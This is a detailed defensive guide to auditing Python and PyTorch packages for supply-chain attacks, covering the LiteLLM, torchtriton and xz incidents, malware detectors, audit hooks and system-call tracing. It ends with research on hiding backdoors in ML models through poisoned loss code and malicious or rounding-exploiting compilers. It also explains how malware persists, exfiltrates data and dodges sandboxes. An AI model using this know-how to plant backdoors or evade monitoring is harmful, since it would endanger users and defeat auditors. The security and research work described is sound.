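The second process was also Python, so it would read the same `.pth` file and start a third, and so on. This probably explains the chain of processes that crashed users' machines and, according to Trend Micro, exposed the attack. agent-framework used the variable `_AF_TEL` to guard against the same mistake.

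The malware used a `.pth` file, which takes effect only when Python next starts. This does not fit PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes the malware as running on installation. Python may start only seconds after installation, but an auditor who watched only the installation could easily have missed the malware running.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions in about two and a half hours. Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 covered only 46 minutes (Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). The number of victims is probably lower than either figure because build systems often download the same package repeatedly.

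According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials by tampering with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran during its builds.

The second attack used the master key to an internal tool, which LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff removed the key from view but never revoked it. In October an attacker used it to steal a GitHub token with control over all of LiteLLM's repositories, and then the tokens of two engineers. On October 21 the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own release system then published the malicious version 1.107.0, so even a valid record of who published it would have named LiteLLM.

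The release put three files in Python's installation directory, which Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, examined:

| File | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|
| `cook.pth` | 12 bytes | Imports `cook.py` whenever Python starts |
| `cook.py` | 22,252 bytes | Decodes, decompresses and runs a program that steals credentials |
| `sitecustomize.py` | 25,509 bytes | Starts a background process that reruns the stealer every hour, then downloads and runs new code |

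A victim who deleted only `cook.pth` would have left the backdoor in `sitecustomize.py`, which also runs every time Python starts. The background process read its server's address from a file on GitHub, so the attacker could move the server without changing anything on the infected machines.

The source distribution contained only one suspicious line, `data = "cook"`, in the build settings. It made the build tool copy a folder called `cook` into each wheel, but the attacker left the folder out of the source distribution. Singh found no trace of it in LiteLLM's public repository either. The wheel's list of contents included the three files, so the installer would not reject them.

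The malware in agent-framework and in both LiteLLM attacks arrived in wheels, so pip's `--only-binary :all:` option, which refuses source distributions, would not have stopped it.

Waiting before installing new versions would have helped more. PyPI recommends setting pip, or a similar installer called uv, to ignore anything published in the last three days. PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours in all three attacks, and it estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the October version stayed up for about two hours and got about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was trying out stolen logins for Amazon's cloud. However, waiting can also delay urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody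 else finds the malware first.

### Packages closer to PyTorch

The torchtriton attack of December 2022 reached users of PyTorch's nightly version without any change to PyTorch's own code. PyTorch distributed a package called `torchtriton` from its own index. Someone registered a package with the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that one instead because PyPI took precedence.

The malicious copy contained a compiled program at `triton/runtime/triton`, which ran when other code imported `triton`. PyTorch's developers said that PyTorch did not import `triton` by default, so some people who installed the package may never have run the malware. If it ran, it could steal the user's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), environment variables and the contents of up to 1,000 files from their home directory.

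The program sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS to look up internet addresses. Almost every networked program needs it, so a monitor that checked only web traffic would probably have detected nothing unusual.

An executable file in a Triton package is not suspicious in itself, because Triton compiles code and comes with tools for doing so. An auditor would have had to compare the package with the copy on PyTorch's own index. PyTorch's developers later renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package under that name on PyPI so that nobody else could use it.

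The closest case in 2026 is PyTorch Lightning, a library that organizes PyTorch training code. Its maintainers confirmed in an advisory, included in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code, apparently for stealing credentials. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the code was in the package's `__init__.py` and ran on import. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the malicious releases to a compromised publisher account, but the maintainers were still investigating the cause as of their last update, on May 12.

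Also in May, Microsoft disclosed an attack on `mistralai`, a package for using the AI company Mistral's models. *mistralai PyPI 2.4.6 Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes how version 2.4.6 downloaded a second program on import and saved it as `/tmp/transformers.pyz`. Many PyTorch users install Hugging Face's Transformers library, so a file with that name would not have looked out of place on their machines.

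### Honest code with the same signs

In all of these attacks, the malware starts early, hides some of its text, reads credentials and sends data somewhere unrelated to the package's purpose. Each of these behaviors also occurs in legitimate software.

Setuptools, a common tool for building packages, installs a `.pth` file with an `import` line so that it can replace an old Python module before any program loads it. Packages that a developer is still editing often have such a file too. On Linux, the auditor can list these lines without starting Python, which would run them:

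```
grep "^import" /path/to/site-packages/*.pth
```

The list is usually short enough to check by hand. Setuptools needs to run before other code loads, but agent-framework doesn't need to run until a program imports it. The auditor should also read the module that each line imports, since the line itself may look as harmless as `import cook`.

Encoded text also has legitimate uses. The script `get-pip.py`, which many people run to install pip, consists mostly of an encoded copy of pip, which it unpacks and runs. A comment at the top describes this, and anyone can compare the unpacked files with pip's public source. Programs also use Base64 to put images and certificates into text files. A web address is already text, though, so encoding the one in agent-framework's malware served only to hide it. PyTorch's torch.fx runs generated code with `exec` but lets the user print it first, while LiteLLM's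 `cook.py` unpacked its code and ran it in a single step.

Access to credentials is harder to judge because AI packages often need it. LiteLLM can't call a paid model without an API key, and a program that downloads a private model from Hugging Face has to read the user's token. Legitimate code usually looks for a particular credential when the user asks for something that requires it, and sends it only to the service that issued it. The stealers took anything whose name suggested it held a credential. Both kinds of code may also read files in `/proc`, but PyTorch reads the memory map of its own process to find a CUDA library, while the agent-framework malware read the environment variables of other people's programs.

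Malicious code can connect to addresses that look legitimate. The October attacker sent the stolen data to an address ending in litellm.dev, which resembles litellm.ai, where LiteLLM's documentation is. In June 2026 a malicious version of the package `pyphetools` downloaded a legitimate JavaScript program from its official GitHub page and used it to run a stealer, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026). It then sent the credentials to a GitHub repository. A company that uses PyTorch could not just block GitHub, because `torch.hub` also downloads from it. The auditor has to find out what the package sends and whether its documentation mentions this.

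A large framework may well contain all four signs. One file might read a token, another decode an image and a third download a model. The auditor should check whether the signs are connected, and above all whether the code sends a credential to anyone other than the service that issued it. In agent-framework, a single module collected the credentials, packed them and sent them. Tracing a credential's path through a large package takes much longer than searching for function names.

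### How well detectors tell them apart

Early detectors mostly searched for suspicious names and patterns. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) tested three of them: PyPI's own checks, Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor and a research tool called Bandit4Mal. They ran the tools on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 random ones, and assumed that nearly all the popular and random packages were harmless. The table shows the share of packages that triggered at least one alert, first when the tool scanned only `setup.py` and then when it scanned every Python file.

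| Packages | PyPI's checks | OSS Detect Backdoor | Bandit4Mal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58.9%, 85.7% | 50.6%, 85.1% | 66.7%, 90.5% |
| Popular | 33.2%, 94.2% | 41.7%, 96.6% | 79.5%, 96.6% |
| Random | 14.9%, 67.8% | 33.1%, 77.2% | 70.2%, 84.6% |

False-positive rates ranged from 15% to 97%. When the three tools scanned every Python file, they all flagged a larger share of the popular packages than of the malicious ones.

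One likely reason is that the popular packages averaged about 31,600 lines of code and the malicious ones about 1,400, so the popular ones had far more lines that could match a rule. The rules were also too broad. In `setup.py`, PyPI's rules for detecting code that starts other programs matched legitimate and malicious packages about equally often. Legitimate packages most often triggered the rule for metaprogramming, which is code that creates or changes other code. Network connections during installation were a better sign that a package was malicious. Vu and colleagues also looked at a few of the legitimate packages that the tools had flagged, including PyMuPDF, and found suspicious patterns but nothing malicious.

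Requiring several alerts before flagging a package did not reliably separate malicious packages from benign ones. When PyPI's checks scanned `setup.py`, no malicious package triggered more than three alerts, but one benign package triggered 45.

Vu and colleagues also interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic. An administrator could spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and PyPI was already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, at roughly a minute each. With 20,000 releases a week, a false-positive rate of 15% would mean 3,000 false alarms. The administrators considered even 0.01%, or two false alarms a week, too many, because real malware already took up all the time they had for reports. PyPI stopped using its own checks and relied on reports from outside researchers. It still works with outside researchers in 2026, and reports from people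 it trusts can now trigger an automatic quarantine.

Newer detectors learn from examples which combinations of functions suggest that a package is malicious. To build MalGuard, Gao, Sun and colleagues (*MALGUARD*, 2025) mapped which functions call which others in known malicious packages. They ranked the functions by their centrality in this map, used a language model to refine the list, and trained a classifier on the result. They then ran MalGuard on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks. It flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious, and PyPI has since removed 109 of those.

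The other 31 alarms amount to a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. This is far below 15%, but still five times the rate that PyPI's administrators rejected. In a trial from December 2025, a detector linked to the software company SAP scanned 91,949 packages and found about 2.48 malicious ones a day, with about 2 false alarms. PyFEX, a detector from June 2026, did better. Of the 222 packages it flagged, 212 were malicious.

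False alarms are hard to eliminate because the newer detectors still rely on functions that legitimate packages also use. In an earlier experiment, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on 132 such features, including creating a folder, starting a process, decoding Base64 and reading an environment variable. A legitimate package that installs a compiler or manages cloud logins may do several of these.

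Less is known about the malware that the detectors missed in these trials, because nobody checked all the packages they didn't flag. Gao and colleagues did measure how detectors' performance changes over time. One classifier, trained on packages from 2021 and 2022, found 80% of the malicious packages from those years but only 53% of those from 2024. A detector that did well when it was published may therefore miss much more malware a couple of years later.

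Another weakness, which matters more for the attacks of 2026, is that Gao and colleagues took their benign examples from packages that had been on PyPI for more than 90 days and had over 1,000 downloads. LiteLLM would easily meet both conditions. PyPI distinguishes malware that arrives as a new package, which is the usual kind, from malware that an attacker injects into an established one. A detector can be very good at finding the first kind and still overlook a few malicious files in a trusted package. A tool that scanned only `.py` files would also have skipped the `.pth` file that contained the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8.

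For an established package, the auditor can compare the new release with the previous one and run the detector only on changed files. This avoids alerts from unchanged files and makes a new `.pth` file in a minor update, such as agent-framework 1.26.2, easy to spot. The comparison is less useful for a major PyTorch release, which may contain thousands of legitimate changes.

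## Checking installed files against source and watching them run

Auditing a package by reading only its public repository can miss malware, because pip installs a file that somebody built and uploaded separately. The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0, for example, was in the wheel but not in the repository. Willison notes in *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that ordinarily nothing guarantees that a file on PyPI matches the published source. The auditor therefore has to start with the installed files and work back to the source.

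### Comparing a wheel with its source

The first step is to find out which build is on the machine, because comparing different builds would turn up many innocent differences. PyTorch published version 2.10.0 for three versions of CUDA, two versions of AMD's equivalent (ROCm), Intel GPUs and machines without a GPU, with separate files for different operating systems. A wheel's file name gives its version and platform, and sometimes a build number. The build number isn't part of the version, so two different wheels can both be version 2.10.0.

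The auditor can then download the same wheel without installing it:

```
pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all: torch==2.10.0
```

`--no-deps` leaves out PyTorch's dependencies, which need their own checks. The other option matters even though pip installs nothing here, because pip may run a source distribution's build code to find out what it depends on. If the user got PyTorch from PyTorch's own index, the auditor has to download from there too.

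Any unzipping program can unpack the wheel without running its code. The list of hashes that the installer checks is in a file called `RECORD`. According to the Python Packaging User Guide, the hashes must be SHA-256 or stronger, and installation should also fail if a file is missing from the list. This script makes the same check:

```python
import base64, csv, hashlib, io, sys, zipfile

with zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1]) as wheel:
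    names = [n for n in wheel.namelist() if not n.endswith("/")]
    record = next(n for n in names
                  if n.endswith(".dist-info/RECORD") and n.count("/") == 1)
    rows = csv.reader(io.StringIO(wheel.read(record).decode()))
    listed = {row[0]: row[1] for row in rows if row}
    for name in names:
        digest = hashlib.sha256(wheel.read(name)).digest()
        text = "sha256=" + base64.urlsafe_b64encode(digest).decode().rstrip("=")
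        if name != record and listed.get(name) != text:
            print("unlisted or changed:", name)
```

It prints nothing for an intact wheel that uses SHA-256, as nearly all do. The check would catch a damaged file or tampering that left `RECORD` unchanged. A careful attacker would update `RECORD` too, so the auditor should also compare the hash of the whole wheel with the one the package index publishes.

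Next, the auditor compares the unpacked wheel with the installed copy. Some differences are normal, because the installer adds a few records and usually compiles each `.py` file into a `.pyc` file, which loads faster. By default, Python runs the `.pyc` file if the size and modification time stored in it match those of the `.py` file. Someone could therefore replace the `.pyc` file and leave the readable source unchanged. After saving a copy as evidence, the auditor can delete the `__pycache__` folders that hold the `.pyc` files, and Python will recompile them from the source.

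The last step is to compare the wheel with the source code. The auditor downloads the source for the tag `v2.10.0` into one folder, unpacks the wheel into another, and lists the differences:

```
diff -rq source/torch wheel/torch
```

The list will be long, but most of it has a simple explanation:

| Difference | Usual reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A `.py` file differs | Rare in an official build | Read every changed line |
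| `version.py` is only in the wheel | The build writes the version and commit into it | Compare the commit with the tag |
| `.pyi` files are only in the wheel | The build generates them for code editors, and Python does not run them | Usually nothing |
| `.so` files are only in the wheel | They are compiled from C++ and CUDA | Inspect or rebuild them |
| C++ files are only in the source | The build compiles them into the libraries | Nothing, unless the libraries look wrong |
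| Another `.py` file is only in the wheel | A script in the repository may generate it | Run that script and compare the results |

The command covers only the `torch` folder. LiteLLM's malware was outside the package's folder, so the auditor should also list everything at the top level of the wheel. A `.pth` file or a `sitecustomize.py` there would be a strong reason to stop.

### The extra line in xz

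In March 2024 a developer found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that SSH logins had become slow, with a failed login taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

In the release archives of xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, the build script `build-to-host.m4` contained a line that was not in the repository. When someone built xz from an archive, this line started a disguised script. The script unpacked the backdoor from two files that looked like test data and built it into the xz library. On some Linux systems, the SSH server loads that library indirectly, which let the backdoor replace a function the server uses to check keys.

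The two test files were in the public repository, but none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used them. Someone reading the repository would have seen compressed data and no code that ran it. Freund (2024) wrote in a follow-up message that building xz from the repository left out the backdoor, even with those files present.

It was normal for the archive to contain files that the repository lacked. Many C projects add generated build scripts to their archives so that users don't have to run the tools that produce them, according to an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response center. A simple comparison would have listed the malicious script among many harmless ones. The auditor would have had to regenerate the harmless ones and check what still differed. The `build-to-host.m4` file came from another project, so comparing it with that project's copy would have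 exposed the extra code.

Freund thought that whoever added the test files was probably involved in the attack, since the same person had discussed "fixes" for the errors the backdoor caused. The attacker was therefore probably authorized to publish xz, and a valid signature on the archive would have made the release look safer than it was.

### What hashes, signatures and rebuilt files prove

Matching hashes show that two files are identical. If the auditor gets the hash from a trustworthy source, a match rules out a change during the download. A signature also shows that someone with a particular private key approved the file, but neither a hash nor a signature shows how the file was made.

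Since November 2024, PyPI has supported attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. According to PyPI (2024), a project gets them by default if it publishes from GitHub Actions with PyPI's standard publishing action and its "Trusted Publishing" system, which replaces stored passwords. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes the steps:

1. GitHub gives the publishing job a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the script that the job runs.
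2. The job creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, a certificate authority run by a project called Sigstore.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the repository and workflow.
4. The job signs the attestation with the private key, which it can then discard.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor. PyPI does not treat an attestation as verified without proof that it is in the log.

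The basic attestation identifies the publisher, for example the file `release.yml` in the repository `pypa/sampleproject`. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* describes a second type, SLSA provenance, which also records the commit and how the build ran. With SLSA provenance, an auditor can compare the wheel with that commit instead of relying on a tag, which the repository's owner can move.

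PyPI's developers warn that an attestation doesn't show whether a publisher is trustworthy or its release is harmless, as the October attack on LiteLLM illustrates.

Attestations are more useful for noticing a change of publisher. If a project's earlier releases all came from one workflow and the newest has no attestation, someone may have uploaded it with a stolen password. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives this as a reason to record attestations in `pylock.toml`, a file that lists the exact packages a program needs. Many packages still have none. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks which of the 360 most downloaded packages on PyPI provide them. An attestation on PyPI doesn't cover a wheel from PyTorch's own index.

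Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence about how a file was made. A build is reproducible if different people can compile the same source and get exactly the same file. If several independent builds match the published wheel, one compromised build machine is very unlikely to have added anything to it.

Exact matches are hard to achieve, though, because details such as the build time can end up in the file. To avoid this, a wheel builder in Debian Linux can read a fixed time from the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable. For PyTorch, the auditor would also need the same compilers, CUDA version and build settings, and a mismatch would most likely come from one of these. Even an exact match shows only that the wheel was built from the source. Anyone who rebuilt xz from its release archive under the right conditions would have rebuilt the backdoor too.

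### A weakness in PyTorch's build machines

Attackers don't need to change the source code if they can take over the machines that build or publish a package. The security researcher John Stawinski described how he and a colleague, Adnan Khan, had broken into PyTorch's build system to report the weakness. Wiz's *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024) dates his account to January 11, 2024.

Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch on GitHub, and automated tests then run the proposed code. PyTorch ran some of these tests on its own machines, known as self-hosted runners. First-time contributors needed a maintainer's approval to start the tests, but previous contributors did not. Researchers became contributors by correcting a typo, then used their next proposal to run their own code on three of PyTorch's machines.

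PyTorch did not wipe these machines between jobs, so the researchers could stay on one and take the credentials of later jobs. They could then replace files in PyTorch's GitHub releases and write to online storage that contained PyTorch releases, although they didn't know which downloads came from that storage. To prove their access, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a release.

They had reported the problem to Meta in August 2023. Meta paid them $5,500 and said it had dealt with the problem. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain Compromise* says the same method threatens other projects with self-hosted runners. The main defenses are to require approval for every outside contributor and to run each job on a fresh machine.

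Reading PyTorch's source would not have revealed a file that an attacker had replaced in this way. If an attacker controlled a machine during an official build, the attestation could still list the right repository and commit. The auditor would have to rebuild PyTorch on another machine or examine the compiled files.

### Inspecting compiled libraries

A compiled library contains machine code, and its original variable names and structure are mostly gone. However, it normally still lists the functions it needs from other libraries. The auditor can compare these lists for two versions without running either:

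```
nm -D --undefined-only old/libtorch_cpu.so | sort > old.txt
nm -D --undefined-only new/libtorch_cpu.so | sort > new.txt
diff old.txt new.txt
```

If `popen` or `system` appears in the list for the first time, the library can now run shell commands, and the auditor should look for the reason in the source. New network functions are weaker evidence because PyTorch already needs some for distributed training. A library can also look up functions while it runs, and those may not appear in the list.

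An even better check is to compare the library with a copy the auditor has compiled from the same commit. The two files probably won't be identical, but their imported and exported functions should match. The auditor can examine any unexplained function in a decompiler, which turns machine code into rough C code.

Decompiling takes a long time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in open-source network programs and compiled them. They gave the models the compiled programs and tools such as the decompiler Ghidra, but no source code. In most tasks, the models had to give the address of the malicious function.

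In one successful test, Claude Opus 4.5 examined a web server with 26 libraries. It first searched the files for suspicious text and found nothing. It then listed the functions each library imported and noticed that one library imported `popen`. The function that called `popen` was named `li_check_debug_header`, and the decompiled code showed that it ran any command an attacker put in a certain web request. Claude took less than five minutes, although the function's name made the task easier.

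The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. In one test it found the right function in the program dnsmasq and saw that it started a shell, but decided this was normal because dnsmasq sometimes runs scripts. It didn't trace the command to its source, a network message that anyone could send. Human auditors can make the same mistake with PyTorch if they accept a compiler call without tracing its input.

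On clean programs, the models also reported nonexistent backdoors or other problems 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, described an attack through a setting that the program reads only as a number. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical scanner needs a false-positive rate below 0.001%.

A later table, in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the backdoors and raised no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false-positive rate of 17%. Thirty-three tasks are too few to show whether a model's false-positive rate is near 0.001%. The table also lacks the much stronger models of late 2026, which may well find more backdoors. But PyTorch's largest libraries are harder to check than the test programs, which were about 40 megabytes, because they take up hundreds of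 megabytes.

### Watching Python with audit hooks

Some questions are easier to answer by running the program. Python 3.8 introduced audit hooks, which *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed so that security tools could monitor what Python was doing. A hook is a function that Python calls when certain events occur, such as importing a module or opening a file. Python's *Audit events table* lists all of these events.

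This script reports some important events during `import torch`, and shows which code requested each network connection:

```python
import sys, traceback

WATCH = ("ctypes.dlopen", "os.system", "pickle.find_class",
         "socket.connect", "socket.getaddrinfo", "subprocess.Popen")

def report(event, args):
    if event in WATCH:
        print(event, args, file=sys.stderr)
        if event.startswith("socket."):
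            traceback.print_stack()

sys.addaudithook(report)
import torch
```

The results vary with the version and the hardware, so the auditor should first run the script on a clean copy of the same build. The table shows roughly what to expect, including three frequent events that the script leaves out to keep its output short.

| Event | Normal during `import torch` | Reason to investigate |
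|---|---|---|
| `import` | Many modules from Python, PyTorch and their dependencies | A module from an unrelated package |
| `exec` | Code from each module, and short functions that Python generates | Code unpacked from a long encoded string |
| `open` | Python files and system files such as `/proc/self/maps` | A file that stores passwords |
| `ctypes.dlopen` | Libraries from PyTorch and NVIDIA | A library in a temporary or download folder |
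| `subprocess.Popen`, `os.system` | Usually none | A shell or a downloaded program |
| `pickle.find_class` | Usually none | Any global, since the program has not loaded a model yet |
| `socket.connect` | None | Any connection |

The `pickle.find_class` event is more useful when a program loads a checkpoint with Python's own pickle reader. It gives the module and name of each global the reader looks up, so `builtins` and `print` would appear if a harmless test file referenced the `print` function.

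Suppose the script reports only library loads on a clean machine, but on a colleague's machine it also prints this (invented) line:

```
socket.connect (<socket.socket fd=5 ...>, ('192.0.2.10', 443))
```

PyTorch doesn't need to contact another computer during import. The calls printed below the line lead to `usage.py` in the `gpu_helper` package, which has registered as a hardware plug-in under `torch.backends`. The auditor sets `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` to 0 and runs the script again. The connection disappears, which confirms that the plug-in was responsible and that PyTorch's own files probably were not.

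The plug-in may still be harmless. If `usage.py` sends its version number to the hardware maker, and the documentation mentions this, it is probably ordinary usage reporting. If the script first collects environment variables whose names contain TOKEN, the auditor should treat the machine as compromised and replace any passwords stored on it. In either case, the next step is to compare the plug-in's wheel with its source.

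### Tracing system calls

Audit hooks report only part of what a program does. Python and its standard library raise the events, so a C++ library can open a connection without triggering one. With `torchtriton`, the malicious copy of Triton from 2022, a hook could have reported that Python started another program, but not that this program then sent data over DNS. The script above also starts too late to record what a `.pth` file does, and malicious Python code can bypass a hook in its own process.

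System calls are harder to avoid. These are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. On Linux, the `strace` tool can record them from the moment Python starts:

```
strace -f -e trace=execve,connect -o calls.txt python -c "import torch"
```

The option `-f` includes any processes that Python starts. Not every connection in the log is network traffic, because `connect` also covers connections between programs on the same machine. For example, a connection to `/var/run/nscd/socket` is usually a request to look up a user name. If a suspicious connection also appears when Python runs an empty program, the auditor should check the start-up files before PyTorch.

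Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of monitoring in *DySec*. They installed 14,271 Python packages, about half of them malicious, on isolated Raspberry Pi computers, and recorded each package's system calls, opened files and network connections for two minutes during and just after installation. A classifier trained on these recordings was right about 96% of the time. It also flagged 11 packages that PyPI considered harmless, and the researchers confirmed that six of them were malicious.

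The procedure accepted only `.zip` and `.tar.gz` files, so it would have skipped the wheels that carried the malware in agent-framework and LiteLLM. It also stopped recording soon after installation, so it could miss code that runs only on import.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that compares the system calls of old and new versions of a program. Lily runs the new version for ten minutes on automatically varied inputs. It raises an alarm if the new version responds to an input with a combination of system calls that is unusual for it and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. This avoids many alarms about ordinary new features.

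In tests on 50 safe and 50 backdoored releases, Lily detected 83% of the backdoors, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. At that rate, 1,000 safe updates would produce about 43 false alarms, but each report in the tests pointed to fewer than a dozen lines of code. Lily can't find a backdoor that was already in the old version. To use it on PyTorch, someone would have to write test programs that pass varied inputs to PyTorch's functions.

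### A safe machine, and code that stays hidden

Suspicious code should run only on a disposable virtual machine that has no real passwords, SSH keys, cloud logins or shared folders, and no route to the internet or the company's network. The auditor can put a fake API key in an environment variable and watch whether the code tries to send it. Python raises the `socket.connect` event before connecting, so the event appears even without a network. If the code uses a hostname instead of an IP address, the lookup will fail first, so the script also watches for `socket.getaddrinfo`.

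Some malware stops when it can't reach a network, before it does anything else of interest. A local server that accepts the connection and records the data can help, but it won't have the commands that the attacker's server would have sent.

Malware may also check whether someone is watching. The xz backdoor became active only if the program was the SSH server and certain terminal and debugging settings were absent. When Freund first started the server by hand, the delay disappeared. The build script added the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package on 64-bit Linux with particular tools. An auditor who compiled xz in the usual way could have produced a clean copy from the malicious archive.

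*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,961 malicious Python packages and found that 59% checked their environment or hid their code in unusual places. About 19% contained malicious code that ran only when a program called a particular function, so installing and importing those packages would not have triggered it. When the researchers tested an existing tool using only what it observed while running the packages, it was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing on a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless packages.

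PyFEX uses a modified Python interpreter that follows both branches of each conditional. If a file or server is missing, PyFEX substitutes an artificial object so the program can continue. It also runs functions that the program never calls. With a language model judging the results, PyFEX detected 99.9% of the malicious packages it was tested on. But it controls only Python code, so it cannot force a compiled library like the one in xz to take a different branch.

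Auditors without such a system can still make the test more realistic. They can give the machine a normal amount of memory, since one piece of ransomware that Wang and colleagues describe went dormant if it found less than 4 gigabytes. They can also run the company's actual training program, use a coverage tool to list the Python lines that never ran, and read those lines by hand. A package as large as PyTorch will have far too many to read, so the auditor should start with plug-ins from other authors and files that differ from the tagged source.

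## Tampering that changes a model's results without a suspicious call

Suppose a bank uses a model to read the amounts on paper checks. An attacker who made the model misread certain amounts could cost the bank a lot of money, even if the malicious code only did arithmetic and never opened a file, started a program or contacted a server. Python's audit hooks and `strace` would then record nothing unusual.

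To avoid discovery, an attacker can use a backdoor, behavior that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or an object in a photo. The model works normally on other inputs, so it passes ordinary accuracy tests. A search for dangerous function names can also miss the backdoor, since it can consist entirely of comparisons, additions and multiplications, which occur throughout PyTorch.

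### The loss computation

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. During training, PyTorch adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, so whoever controls the loss code can strongly influence what the model learns.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only the loss code, without seeing the training data or the finished model. During training, their code copied some inputs, added a trigger to them, and trained the model to give the attacker's answer on those copies. The table shows four of their experiments. Each pair of figures gives the result without the backdoor, then with it.

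| Normal task | Trigger | Backdoor behavior | Accuracy on normal task | Accuracy on backdoor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize objects in photos | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | A pixel pattern | Multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Call the review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

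Normal accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, which probably nobody would notice. In the last experiment, the attacker doesn't need to supply the input, because anyone who mentions Ed Wood in a review triggers the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular PyTorch projects checked only the shape of the loss (its dimensions), not its value. An auditor can check the value by hand. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is then ln(e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1) − 2.0, or about 0.417. If the project's code returns something else, the auditor should find out why. The reason may be innocent, such as a penalty on large weights. A single check at the start isn't enough, because malicious code can stay inactive until training is nearly finished or affect only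 some batches of data.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest a broader check. PyTorch records the operations that produce the loss and uses them to calculate how to adjust the model's weights. Training on copies of the inputs that contain the trigger requires running the model again, which adds operations to the record. The auditor can compare the record at every training step with one that an expert has reviewed. This works only if the attacker can't alter the reviewed record and has changed nothing but the loss code.

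### The compiler

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) modified TVM, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models, to insert a trigger detector into the models it compiled. The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Inspecting the training data, the weights or the model's source code would not have revealed the backdoor, because all three were clean.

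One trigger was the spacing between the "and"s in a passage of text. Another changed the colors in a small patch of an image by the smallest possible step, a difference people can't see.

In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines of decompiled code to a 12,000-line function. Those lines contain no programming errors, so tools that look for errors would not flag them. Clifford and colleagues also considered metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes a model in ways that should not affect its output and checks that it stays the same. The malicious compiler would pass this test because it would add the same backdoor to both versions.

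Comparing the compiled model with the uncompiled one would expose the backdoor if a test input contained the trigger. However, a difference in their outputs does not prove that the compiler is malicious. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used unmodified compilers and put the attack in the model.

Chen and colleagues' attack relies on rounding. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Compilers such as Inductor reorder and combine operations to save time, so a compiled model's results differ slightly from those of the uncompiled model. Chen and colleagues built models that amplify this difference when a trigger is present.

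The tests covered six image classifiers and three compilers, including PyTorch's, on CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than guessing would, but after compilation it did so 96.6% to 100% of the time. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled models. The attack can also target a particular combination of compiler and hardware. One model gave the attacker's answer 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but only about 11% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, in five other setups. An auditor therefore has to test the model with the compiler and hardware that the company will use.

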